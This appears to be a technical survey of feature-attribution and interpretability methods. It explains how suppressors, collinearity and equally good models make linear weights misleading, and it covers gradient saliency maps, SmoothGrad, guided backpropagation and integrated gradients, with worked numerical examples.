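| Estimate | Average correlation with the true pattern |
|---|---|
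| Weights, no penalty | 0.44 |
| Weights, lasso penalty | 0.65 |
| Weights, penalty on squared weights | 0.76 |
| Each sensor's correlation with the class | 0.87 |
| Activation patterns; each sensor's covariance with the class | 0.96–0.99 |

All three sets of weights were large in the corner that had only the distractor. They were also stable across datasets and would have passed a test of statistical significance, so checking for stability or significance would not catch the mistake.

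Activation patterns and weights from real recordings can be checked against physics, because a small source inside the brain produces a smooth field across the scalp. For five rhythms extracted from one resting person's scalp recording, the fields of single sources had correlations of 0.96 to 0.98 with the activation patterns, but only 0.27 to 0.56 with the weights.

### Collinear features

When features are strongly correlated, the weights also become uncertain. Floor area and number of rooms rise together, so a dataset of flats contains few large flats with few rooms, and the training program has little evidence for separating the two effects. Statisticians call this collinearity and measure its cost with the variance inflation factor:

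VIFⱼ = 1 / (1 − Rⱼ²)

Rⱼ² is the share of feature j's variance that a linear regression on the other features accounts for. With two features, it is their squared correlation. A correlation of 0.95 gives 1/(1 − 0.9025) ≈ 10, so each estimated weight has about ten times the variance, and about 3.2 times the standard error, that it would have if the features were uncorrelated.

Suppose that in a sample of 100 flats, price has a correlation of 0.60 with area and 0.55 with rooms, and the correlation between area and rooms is 0.95. If all three are standardised, a regression on rooms alone gives rooms a weight of 0.55. Adding area to the model changes the weight on rooms to

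(0.55 − 0.95 × 0.60) / (1 − 0.95²) ≈ −0.21,

and area gets 0.79. The sign has flipped, but the standard error is about 0.26, so the data don't settle whether the weight is positive or negative. In another sample, both features might have a correlation of 0.58 with price. Each would then get a weight of 0.30. The two formulas look very different, yet their predictions typically differ by only 0.16 standard deviations of price.

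Collecting more data reduces this kind of uncertainty. With 10,000 flats the standard error would be about 0.026, and a weight of −0.21 would be clear evidence that among flats of equal area, those with more rooms sell for less. But a suppressor's weight doesn't shrink away as the data grow, and the variance inflation factor doesn't reveal it. In the example of Haufe and colleagues, the two features have a correlation of −0.43 and a variance inflation factor of 1.2, well below the 5 or 10 at which analysts usually start to worry.

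The curves of generalized additive models have the same weakness, and the dependence between features that causes it can be nonlinear. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (2023) shows that this dependence, called concurvity, can make the curves much harder to interpret. It proposes a training penalty on correlations between the features after the curves have transformed them. In *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, Zhang, Martinelli and John (2024) reviewed several ways different sets of curves can represent the same model, and urged caution in calling these models interpretable or suitable for safety-critical uses.

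### Equally good models

The flats also show that a wide range of weights can fit the data almost equally well. If an analyst accepts any weights whose mean squared error is within 1% of the minimum, the weight on rooms can be anywhere from −0.46 to 0.05. If the margin is 5%, it can be anywhere from −0.78 to 0.37.

Breiman described this problem in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001) and named it the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Choosing 5 features out of 30 for a linear regression allows about 140,000 combinations. Breiman observed that many of these generally have an error within 1% of the lowest, and that each suggests that different features matter. The usual practice is to publish the model with the lowest error and interpret its coefficients, although a slightly different sample could have led to a different choice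 of model.

In *All Models Are Wrong, but Many Are Useful* (2019), Fisher, Rudin and Dominici proposed studying all the good models in a class, such as all linear models whose error is within a chosen margin. They measure a model's reliance on a feature by how much its error grows when the feature's values are shuffled, then find the lowest and highest reliance among the good models. If even the lowest is substantial, every good model in the class relies on the feature. If the lowest is nil and the highest is large, some good models rely heavily on the feature and others don't rely on it at all, so the data don't settle how much it matters.

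They applied this to COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Among models that predicted about equally well, some did not use race or sex and others relied on them somewhat, so accuracy alone was not enough to tell whether COMPAS relied on them.

A range is less misleading than a single coefficient, but it still describes models rather than the data. In the example with weights (1, 2), every model close to the minimum error relies on the second feature. An analyst would correctly conclude that this feature is indispensable for prediction, but might then wrongly infer that it differs between the classes.

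### Coefficients as causal effects

Medical papers often describe their patients in Table 1 and list all the coefficients of a regression in Table 2. Westreich and Greenland (2013) coined the term "Table 2 fallacy" for reading each of these coefficients as the effect of its feature.

Suppose each unit of blood pressure raises a risk score by 0.5, and each year of age raises the score by 0.2 directly and raises blood pressure by 0.6 units. A regression on both features gives coefficients of 0.5 for blood pressure and 0.2 for age. The blood pressure coefficient is the full effect of blood pressure, since the model has adjusted for age, which influences both blood pressure and risk. But a year of age raises the score by a total of 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. The age coefficient leaves out the effect that passes through blood pressure, so a reader who took it for the whole effect of age would understate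 that effect by more than half.

Researchers choose the features in such a model to isolate one effect, and isolating the effect of another feature may require a different selection. If income influences both smoking and heart disease, a drug study might adjust adequately for smoking and still report a smoking coefficient that partly reflects the effect of income. Suppressors are an extreme case. In the model with the blood marker, sex has a large coefficient but no effect on the disease.

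### The statistical association property

Because of suppressors, Wilming, Budding and colleagues proposed that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) calls this requirement the "statistical association property" and uses it to judge methods that score features. A method has the property if every feature it gives a significantly non-zero score is statistically associated with the target. Using a linear model's weights as scores fails this test, because suppressors get non-zero weights. Many methods for explaining neural networks also fail, because on a linear model they reduce to the weights or something close to them.

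Haufe, Wilming and colleagues argue that explanations need the property to serve the purposes people usually have for them. A radiologist who rejects a model because it gives importance to healthy tissue may be rejecting a good model that uses the tissue to cancel noise. A scientist who looks for disease genes among the features with large weights may waste time on suppressors. A patient who changes a suppressor may improve the model's prediction without improving their health.

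Coefficients can also mislead auditors who are looking for discrimination. Suppose interviewers score men 10 points too high, and ability doesn't depend on sex. The best model of ability subtracts 10 points from men's scores, so its large weight on sex makes its output independent of sex. If an auditor had the company delete the feature, the model would favor men.

Even a simple model can have misleading coefficients. In the paper's two examples, the best linear model is unique, so any linear model that avoids the suppressor is less accurate. The weights alone also aren't enough to identify a feature's role. Weights of 1 and −1 might mean that the second feature cancels noise in the first, as with the two sensors, or that the two features are independent and each provides separate information about the target. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how the features are related in the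 data. For this reason, *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability misleading.

The property is demanding, and its definition considers one feature at a time. Suppose the target is positive when two independent signals have the same sign and negative when they have opposite signs. Neither signal alone is associated with the target, but together they determine it. Read strictly, the property would forbid giving importance to either signal. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues present the property as necessary for the purposes they list, but this example suggests that it needs a broader form where features interact. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis covered only a linear problem, and that suppressors in real data are rarely completely unrelated to the target.

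### How often the weights mislead

Nobody in this debate disputes that the weights correctly describe the function. Wilming, Budding and colleagues distinguish the features that influence a model's decision from those that are associated with the target. In a linear model, the features that influence the decision are the ones with non-zero weights, and some people need to know which those are. If the second sensor in the example with weights (1, 2) breaks and reads 1 too high, the score shifts by 2, twice as much as it would for the same error in the first sensor. An engineer who consulted the activation pattern would think that the second sensor could fail without affecting the score.

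Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, objected that the known examples of suppressors making weight maps misleading had unusually weak signals. To test how often the problem occurs, they took a five-minute resting recording from electrodes in the brain of a patient with epilepsy and kept the 38 electrodes with clean data. They divided the recording into trials of two imaginary conditions and added an artificial signal to one condition, varying its strength and the number of electrodes that received it. Then they trained two kinds of linear classifier and checked whether electrodes without the signal ranked high.

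These false positives appeared when the signal was weak and disappeared when it was strong. In most cases they were unlikely to rank among the top ten electrodes. Testing the electrodes one at a time, which is close to what an activation pattern does, also produced false positives, but when the signal was strong.

This is good evidence that weights are often a usable guide, but it comes from one patient's recording. The researchers did not vary the correlations between electrodes, which create suppressors, and they noted that it is hard to know which of their simulated cases a real problem resembles. The ratio −c·s₁/s₂ doesn't depend on signal strength, so the best possible classifier uses a suppressor just as much when the signal is strong. The improvement with stronger signals probably comes from the training methods, which gain little from cancelling noise once the classes are easy to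 separate.

Sparse models help more modestly. Haufe and colleagues showed in 2013 that a sparsity penalty doesn't make the weights show which features carry the signal, since the best short list of features may include a suppressor. In their 2026 paper, they grant that sparsity leaves fewer features to investigate. An analyst can plot each of five features against the outcome and ask an expert about any that has a large weight but no visible relation to it, which would be impractical with 4,000.

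### Patterns for curves and neural networks

The original activation pattern works only for linear models. *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) extends it to generalized additive models under the name PatternGAM. PatternGAM measures how the height of each feature's curve varies together with the model's total output. For each feature, it then fits a logistic regression with that feature's curve as the only input and uses the result to rescale the curve, so the curve of a pure suppressor becomes flat.

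On XAI-TRIS, a set of artificial images in which the researchers know which pixels carry information, PatternGAM did significantly better than popular attribution methods and than the usual reading of GAM curves. Clark and colleagues also applied it to hospital records, to a model that predicts deaths. Comparing the original curves with the rescaled ones revealed three kinds of feature that the original curves would misrepresent:

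- features that predict death by themselves but that the model hardly uses, because other features make them redundant
- suppressors with no information about death
- features with some information that the model uses in the opposite direction.

The last kind can produce alarming explanations. Clark and colleagues show an example by Martin and Haufe in which ordinary Shapley values make a high body mass index appear to lower the risk of diabetes. The sign reverses when the calculation accounts for the causal relations between the features.

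*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) presents PatternLocal, which explains single predictions of models such as neural networks. It first fits a linear model around the input, for instance with LIME. Then it runs training examples near that input through the linear model and computes how each feature varies together with that model's output.

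The researchers illustrate this with the two signals whose signs matter only in combination. The features are

x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d,

and the best classifier checks the sign of (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). At the input (2, 1, 0), the gradient of this product is (1, 2, 1), so a local linear model gives the suppressor x₃ as much weight as x₁. The covariance of x₃ with the linear model's output is the variance of d times (1 − 2 + 1), which is zero. The resulting pattern is (1, 2, 0).

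This cancellation assumes that the nearby examples have the same covariances as the whole dataset. In a very small round neighbourhood, the features become almost uncorrelated, and the pattern reverts to the gradient, which gives weight to the suppressor. The neighbourhood must therefore be wide enough to preserve the correlations, although a wide one fits the network's local behaviour less well.

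Gjølbye and colleagues compared PatternLocal with other explanation methods on XAI-TRIS, using networks that classified at least 90% of the images correctly. PatternLocal clearly did best when the class depended on a combination of two shapes, and when the shapes could move and rotate against independent background noise. With moving shapes and correlated noise, it still beat the other explanation methods, but two simple edge detectors, which ignore the network, did as well or better. The shapes' sharp edges suit edge detectors, which lost this advantage on artificial brain scans with soft-edged lesions.

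The researchers tuned every method's settings on images with planted features, where they knew the right answer (a later section covers such tests). This makes the comparison fair, but nobody can tune a method that way on real data. PatternLocal also needs training examples similar to the input, and it works best if they line up, as medical scans do, unlike holiday photographs. Linear probes, which are small classifiers trained on a network's activations, have the original problem in its simplest form, because the direction a probe finds is also a weight vector.

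## Gradient maps as local slopes of a neural network

Backpropagation, the algorithm that training programs use to adjust weights, finds the slope of a network's output for every input number with one run forwards and one backwards. A colour photograph 224 pixels wide and 224 high consists of 150,528 numbers, so finding the slopes by nudging one number at a time and rerunning the network would take 150,528 extra runs.

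### One backward pass

Take the small network from the background section:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 4)
s_A = 2h₁ + h₂
s_B = 3h₂ + 1

At the input (4, 1), the forward pass gives activations of 3 and 1 and a logit s_A of 7. The backward pass starts at s_A and works towards the inputs.

1. The logit rises by 2 for each unit of h₁ and by 1 for each unit of h₂, so the two neurons receive the signals 2 and 1.
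2. Each ReLU multiplies its signal by its own slope. Both neurons are on here, so both signals pass unchanged.
3. Each input multiplies the signals by its weights and adds them up. The slope for x₁ is 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, and the slope for x₂ is 2 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −1.

In a deeper network, the program repeats the last two steps at every layer.

Simonyan and colleagues turned these slopes into a picture, using a network that sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. They computed the slope of the highest-scoring class's logit with respect to the red, green and blue values of every pixel, and used the largest of the three magnitudes as the pixel's brightness in the map. To check whether bright pixels lie on the object, they treated the brightest 5% as probable object and the dimmest 30% as probable background, and a segmentation program used the colours to assign the remaining pixels to one or the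 other. In a 2013 contest for locating objects, this method had an error rate of 46.4%. The winner had 29.9%, but its training data included the objects' positions, while Simonyan and colleagues' network was trained only on class labels.

Using magnitudes discards the direction of each effect. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) found that this made maps of ordinary photographs clearer. The paper suggested that a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one have slopes of opposite signs, even though both images show a ball. The sign is worth keeping for handwritten digits that are always white on black.

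### Where the slope applies

The gradient (3, −1) is the coefficient vector of the linear model 3x₁ − x₂ − 4, which gives the network's logit while both neurons are on. It therefore has the weaknesses of any coefficient vector, including large weights on suppressors. With x₂ at 1, the linear model holds only while x₁ is above 3. If x₁ falls to 2, the linear formula gives a logit of 1, but the network's logit is 2. At the input (1, 2), both neurons are off and the gradient is (0, 0), yet raising x₁ to 3 would raise the logit from 0 to 3.

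A smooth function can also have a gradient close to zero for a feature that matters a great deal. Consider

f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x).

Between x = 0 and x = 1, the output rises from 0 to 0.993, while the slope, 5e^(−5x), falls from 5 to 0.034. This is called saturation. At x = 1 the feature has already had nearly all the effect it can have, so increasing it further changes the output very little. The slope there correctly describes the effect of a small change, but it is badly misleading as a measure of how much the feature contributed to the output. Integrated gradients, which the next section explains, adds up the slopes between a baseline and the input and recovers the 0.993.

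As in logistic regression, the slope of a predicted probability shrinks as the probability approaches 0% or 100%, so the gradient map of a very confident prediction is almost blank unless the analyst rescales it.

### Multiplying by the input

Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the feature's value:

xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

A feature's gradient times its value is its contribution in the local linear model, compared with a value of zero. At (4, 1), the contributions to s_A are 3 × 4 = 12 and −1 × 1 = −1. They add up to 11, but the logit is 7 because the local model also has an intercept of −4. In a ReLU network without biases, the intercept is always zero, so the contributions add up to the output.

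Multiplying the gradient by the input doesn't fix saturation, since the product in the example above is still only 1 × 0.034 = 0.034. It also makes the result depend on what an input of zero represents. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if black is coded as 0, the map of a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball, however much the classifier depends on it. The multiplied maps look sharper than plain gradient maps, but some of that sharpness may come from the photograph, since multiplying by an image with a crisp edge can add that edge to a map that has none.

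### Changing the rule at the ReLU

Zeiler and Fergus's *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) uses a deconvolutional network to show what pattern in an image excites a particular neuron. It runs the original network in reverse, from that neuron down to the pixels. Simonyan and colleagues showed that this is the same calculation as backpropagation except at the ReLUs. *Striving for Simplicity*, by Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), combined the two methods' rules for ReLUs into guided backpropagation. In the rules below, z is the value that entered a ReLU on the forward pass, and R is the signal that reaches it on the way back.

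| Method | The ReLU passes R on if | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | z > 0 | signals at neurons that are off |
| Deconvolution | R > 0 | negative signals |
| Guided backpropagation | z > 0 and R > 0 | both |

Only the first rule gives the slope at the given input. At (2, 1), where h₂ is off, the gradient of s_A is (2, −2). Deconvolution still passes the signal through h₂ and gives (3, −1), which is the gradient at a different input.

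Guided backpropagation ignores neurons that are off, but it also ignores active neurons that lower the output. Suppose the output is the lead of class A over class B, s_A − s_B = 2h₁ − 2h₂ − 1, at the input (4, 1). Raising x₁ by one unit adds 2 to the lead through h₁ and subtracts 2 through h₂, so the slope for x₁ is zero. The full gradient is (0, −4). Guided backpropagation drops the negative signal at h₂ and gives (2, −2), so x₁ appears to favour class A even though changing it slightly doesn't affect the lead.

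A true slope of zero can therefore hide two strong effects that cancel. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes the gradient of a ReLU network as the total weight of its positive paths minus that of its negative paths. An analyst who wants to see both effects has to keep both totals, but guided backpropagation keeps only some of the positive paths. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, list the inability to identify negative influences as a clear drawback of deconvolution and guided backpropagation.

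Springenberg and colleagues judged the methods by how the pictures looked. Their network had no pooling layers, and for its highest layers deconvolution produced no recognisable shapes, while guided backpropagation produced sharp ones. They described both results as "imputed" gradients and used them to visualise what neurons respond to. Neither method measures how much a pixel affects a class score, although people often read the maps that way. A later section describes tests in which guided backpropagation gives similar pictures even after researchers randomise the network's weights.

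### Why the maps are noisy

Plain gradient maps usually look speckled, with bright and dark pixels side by side on the same object. Bau (2024), in *Salience Maps*, finds it implausible that the dark pixels are unimportant, since they probably belong to the same shape. The older method of sliding a grey square over the image and recording the drop in the score gives smoother maps, but it needs hundreds of runs of the network per image, and the square's size and colour are arbitrary.

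The speckle arises partly because a deep network's slopes can differ greatly between neighbouring inputs. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied randomly weighted networks that take a single number and return another. They computed the slope at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. Neighbouring inputs had similar slopes when the network had one hidden layer, but with 24 layers the slopes looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

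The explanation lies in the paths that a signal can take through the network. A gradient adds up the contributions of all paths on which every neuron is on. Suppose that half the neurons in each layer are on for one input, and that half of those are also on for a second input. Each layer then halves the share of paths that the two inputs have in common, so after L layers the correlation between their gradients is

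1 / 2^L,

or about 0.001 for ten layers. Many modern networks have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. With these and a standard rescaling of the activations, the correlation falls only in proportion to 1/√L. In one 100-layer example it is still 0.7 if the network multiplies each layer's addition by 0.1, though only 0.1 without that factor.

These results describe networks before training. Balduzzi and colleagues expected the shattering to lessen during training, but it doesn't vanish. Smilkov and colleagues tested a trained image classifier on a series of images that changed in small steps from a photograph to a copy with noise too faint for people to notice. The classifier gave the right answer for every image, but the slopes for a single pixel fluctuated sharply.

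### SmoothGrad

Smilkov and colleagues proposed averaging the fluctuations away. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image, computes the gradient map M, repeats this n times and takes the mean:

M̂(x) = (1/n) · [M(x + ε₁) + … + M(x + εₙ)]

Each ε is a new sample of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. They found that a σ of 10–20% of the range of pixel values gave the clearest maps, and that increasing the number of copies beyond 50 made little visible difference.

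SmoothGrad's average gradient is the slope of a blurred version of the network, whose output at x is the network's average output over noisy copies of x. For example, a ReLU with an input of −0.5 is off and has a slope of 0. If σ is 0.5, the noise switches it on in 16% of the copies, so its SmoothGrad slope is 0.16. SmoothGrad can therefore pick up effects just beyond a fold that the plain gradient misses. It helps much less with saturation. In the example with f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), a σ of 0.2 raises the slope at x = 1 only from 0.034 to 0.056.

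Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, warn that this interpretation fails if the analyst takes the magnitude of each slope before averaging. Suppose a pixel's slope is +1 in half of the noisy copies and −1 in the rest. The signed average is 0, so the blurred network is flat in that direction. The average magnitude is 1, which measures how steep the original network typically is nearby but isn't the slope of any blurred network.

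Smilkov and colleagues supported their method by looking at 200 images, and acknowledged that there was no ground truth for scoring the maps. They suspected that the fluctuations were "essentially meaningless", but left open the possibility that scattered pixels matter to the network.

More recent evidence supports that possibility. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) trained networks that were identical except for how sharply their ReLUs bend, using three image datasets, one of them at two resolutions. Networks with sharper bends had gradient maps with more fine-grained variation, so the noise comes at least partly from the function the network computes. A method that smooths the map afterwards explains a substitute for the network, and Mehrpanah and colleagues call the difference the "explanation gap". They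 measure it by comparing how much fine detail the original and smoothed maps contain. This is a limited measure of faithfulness because two maps can have equally fine detail but highlight different parts of the image.

Whether to smooth a gradient map depends on the size of the change an analyst wants to study. The speckled, unsmoothed map is needed to study attacks that alter each pixel imperceptibly, because it gives the slopes those attacks exploit. If the analyst wants to know what would happen if the dog's ear were missing, the slope at a single point is a poor guide to such a large change, and a local average of slopes may be better.

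### Adding the same function to every logit

All the maps so far start from the logit of one class. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, raised a basic objection to this. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding any function g(x) to all of them leaves every probability unchanged for every input. But it adds the gradient of g to the gradient of each logit:

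new logit: sᵢ(x) + g(x)
new gradient: ∇sᵢ(x) + ∇g(x)

Since g can be any function, we can choose it to produce any map. In the small network, adding 10x₂ − 3x₁ to both logits changes the gradient of s_A at (4, 1) from (3, −1) to (0, 9). Raising x₂ still makes class A less probable, even though the new map suggests that it strongly favours class A.

The small network shows that this problem can occur even when nobody has altered the logits. In its original gradient for s_A, x₁ ranks first. But a small increase in x₁ raises both logits by the same amount, and the gradient of s_A − s_B is (0, −4), so only x₂ affects the probabilities at this point. An analyst can avoid the error by explaining the difference between two logits or the logarithm of a probability, since neither changes when g is added.

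These quantities also have weaknesses. When a prediction is confident, the slopes of the log-probability are close to zero, so noise from training can be larger than they are. Srinivas and Fleuret also add a tiny, rapid ripple to the training loss, which is minus the log-probability of the correct class. A ripple of 0.001 sin(10,000x) changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change a slope by 10.

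Srinivas and Fleuret propose that logit gradients often outline the object, even though they can be anything, because a classifier contains an accidental model of what its images look like. If we treat e to the power of a class's logit as proportional to the probability density of images in that class, the logit's gradient shows which changes would make the image more typical of the class. Ordinary training doesn't require this density to resemble the real distribution of images. If the two happen to be similar, the gradient map will follow the shapes of real objects, but it will then be informative about the data rather than about how the network separates the classes.

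To test this, they trained four versions of a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One version had an extra training term, score matching, that brings the implicit density closer to the data, and another had a term that does the opposite. A third had a penalty on gradient size. They then generated images by following each network's logit gradients from a random start, and used a separate classifier to check whether the images belonged to the intended class.

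| Training | Accuracy on photographs | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Opposite of score matching | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| Penalty on gradient size | 76.6% | 80.1% |

The maps ranked in a similar order when the researchers blanked out the pixels with the smallest gradients. The networks with score matching or the gradient penalty kept their accuracy best, and the network with the opposite term did worst. Maps from the first two were even better than the ordinary network's own map at identifying pixels that the ordinary network did not need, as one would expect if the maps contain information about photographs in general.

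The evidence is not conclusive, because the gradient penalty worked as well as score matching even though it doesn't target the density. Both may help by making the network smoother. The ordinary network also assigned a higher density to noisy images than to real ones, so its implicit model of photographs can't be very good. Srinivas and Fleuret nevertheless advised practitioners to avoid logit gradients, or at least to take them from networks trained with score matching or the gradient penalty.

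### Do large gradients mark the features that matter?

In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested whether pixels with larger gradients matter more to the prediction, as most uses of these maps assume. They ranked each image's pixels by gradient magnitude and made two new datasets, one with only the top-ranked pixels (for example, the top 10%) and one with only the same number from the bottom. They trained a new network on each dataset and subtracted the accuracy of the network trained on bottom-ranked pixels from that of the network trained on top-ranked pixels. A random ranking would give a difference of about zero.

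For simple networks trained on photographs of house numbers, the difference was positive, as the assumption predicts. On small pictures of clothing, ranking pixels by gradient did no better than ranking them at random for most fractions of pixels. For deeper networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on ten groups of ImageNet photographs, the difference was negative whenever less than 40% of the pixels were kept, which means the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful for classification than those with the largest.

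The results changed after adversarial training. In this method, a program slightly alters each training image in the way that most increases the network's error, and the network learns to classify the altered image correctly. After this training, the difference was positive on all four datasets, and it was larger when the program could make larger alterations.

This test relies on new networks, which may use the remaining pixels differently from the original one, and the pattern of blanks could reveal the class. Shah and colleagues therefore built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they knew which part of each image mattered. Each image has two blocks, stacked in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a fixed pattern of lines that carries no information. Networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and erasing the pattern changed almost none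 of their predictions. Yet the gradient maps of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks. When the researchers always put the digit at the top, the maps highlighted only the digit.

They concluded that the map of one image also marks places where the evidence appears in other images, and called this feature leakage. A simplified dataset shows why this happens. Each input is a list of ten numbers. One of the first five, the signal, is +1 or −1, and the other nine numbers are zero. The sign of the signal is the class, so the sum of the first five numbers classifies every input correctly. The slope of this sum is 1 for each of the five, wherever the signal is. Shah and colleagues proved that a very wide network with one hidden layer can also end up with equally large slopes at every position where the signal could be and zero slopes where it never is. In their experiments, networks with 10,000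 hidden neurons did so.

These slopes are correct. If the signal is in third place, raising the first number would still raise the score. But the slopes measure what would change the output, while Shah and colleagues were asking which part of the input had produced it. Gradient times input would pick out the third number here, because the other nine are zero. It would help less with BlockMNIST, where the uninformative pattern has non-zero pixels.

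The list of ten numbers also suggests how adversarial training removes the leakage. Suppose the program may change every number by up to 0.35. Lowering each of the first five by 0.35 takes 1.75 off their sum, enough to turn a total of 1 into −0.75 and flip the answer. A network whose output doesn't depend on values between −0.35 and 0.35 is safe from this attack, and its slope is zero for every number that is zero. The gradients of Shah and colleagues' adversarially trained network highlighted only the number that held the signal. They left open how far such an explanation extends to real images.

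Adversarial training produces a different network, so the new network's clean map can't explain the predictions of an ordinary network already in use. It is an option for people who can still choose how to train. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) combines adversarial training with smoothing of the network's internal feature maps, on the view that the quality of an explanation depends on the trained model as well as the explanation method.

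### Gradients in language models

A language model converts each token, a word or part of a word, into a long list of numbers. Backpropagation gives the slope of the model's output with respect to each number, and analysts combine these slopes into one score per token, for instance by multiplying each slope by its number and adding the results. The slopes describe the effect of tiny changes to the list, but a slightly changed list usually doesn't correspond to any token. People who ask why a word mattered want to know what would happen if it were missing or different, which is a large change.

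*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) rejects gradient attribution for this reason. It calls an attribution faithful only if the scores predict, within a set tolerance, the effect of making a specified change, such as replacing a token with a mask. Slopes fail this requirement because they describe much smaller changes than the ones people have in mind.

Gradient maps face a difficulty with chatbots that they don't face with image classifiers, because chatbots produce their answers one token at a time. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that noise can accumulate over these steps, and proposes combining gradients with the model's attention weights at each step. Earlier parts of an answer also influence later ones. If a model reads two prices, writes down their sum and then uses the sum in its conclusion,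 a map that connects the conclusion directly to the prompt can miss the prices.

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) follows such indirect routes by linking the attributions of all generated tokens into a graph. On two question sets, with 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, the graph beat separate attribution in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. The tests altered the prompt and measured the effect on the output, so the result doesn't depend on whether the explanations look convincing.

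Gradients are better than other internal signals in some cases and worse in others. *ICE* (2026) compared them with attention weights in seven language models and six languages, using tests that alter the input. For the model LFM2 in French, gradients scored 73.4% for faithfulness and attention scored 59.6%. For Qwen in German, attention scored slightly higher, with 82.7% against 80.4% for gradients. A model's confidence in its answer did not predict how faithful the explanation was.

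Researchers now also use gradients to search inside language models, as *Playing the Network Backward* describes. To find out which internal components produce a behaviour, they can replace one component's activation with its value from a different prompt and see how the output changes. This takes a separate run for each component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one backward pass:

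estimated effect = slope × (new activation − old activation)

Saturation also affects this estimate. If the output depends on an activation x as 1 − e^(−5x), replacing a value of 1 with 0 lowers the output by 0.993, but the estimated drop is 0.034. Researchers who rerun the model only for the components with the largest estimates will find the ones whose effects were overestimated, but they will not test components whose estimates are too small because of saturation.

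## Dividing an output among the inputs

Several methods divide a network's output into shares, one for each input feature. The shares add up to a fixed total, usually the output minus the output at a baseline, which is a reference input such as a black image. Researchers call this property completeness. A linear model's contributions, each a coefficient times the feature's distance from its average, already have it. In a neural network, the slopes change between the baseline and the input, and the methods differ in how they handle this.

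Take a network with one hidden neuron:

f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

The output equals x₁ + x₂ until the sum reaches 1, and stays at 1 for larger sums. At (2, 1) the neuron is off, so the gradient and gradient times input are both (0, 0). Yet the output rises from 0 at (0, 0) to 1 at (2, 1), and the two features together account for that rise.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed moving in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, averaging the slopes along the way, and multiplying each average by the distance that the feature moved:

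shareᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

On the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1), the point at fraction α is (2α, α). Its features add up to 3α, so the neuron is on for the first third of the line. Both slopes are 1 during that third and 0 afterwards, so both averages are 1/3. Multiplying each average by the distance its feature moves gives 2/3 for the first feature, which moves by 2, and 1/3 for the second, which moves by 1.

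The shares add up to 1, the whole change in the output. Each small step along the line changes the output by the sum of each input's slope times that input's change, and these small changes add up to the total. This requires the slopes to exist at almost every point on the line. They don't exist for min(x₁, x₂) on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), because the function has a fold all along that line.

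A program approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at evenly spaced points. In the example, the neuron is on at only six of 20 points, so the shares are 0.6 and 0.3, and their sum is 10% short of the total. With 300 points, the sum is 1% short. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct total, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation network. Comparing the sum with the total is an easy way to check whether the approximation is good enough.

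The researchers also used the method to find faults in networks. In a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a protein, several atoms of one molecule had identical shares of the output although they were bonded to different atoms. This happened because the architecture did not fully combine the information about atoms with the information about pairs of atoms. In a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they need, the name "Charles" counted as evidence for a yes-or-no question. The molecule case is more convincing because the researchers confirmed the fault by inspecting the architecture.

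### The choice of baseline

The shares depend on the baseline the analyst compares the input with. Here are the shares for the same network and input, (2, 1), with four baselines.

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| (−1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With (1, 0) as the baseline, the output is constant along the whole line, so there is no change in output to divide among the features. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose output is close to zero, but the other three baselines all have an output of exactly zero and still give different rankings of the features.

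They also ask that the baseline contain no signal, and suggest a black image for photographs and a list of zeros for each token of a text. A feature that equals its baseline value always gets a share of zero, because its value does not change between the baseline and the input, so black pixels get no credit with a black baseline, just as in gradient times input.

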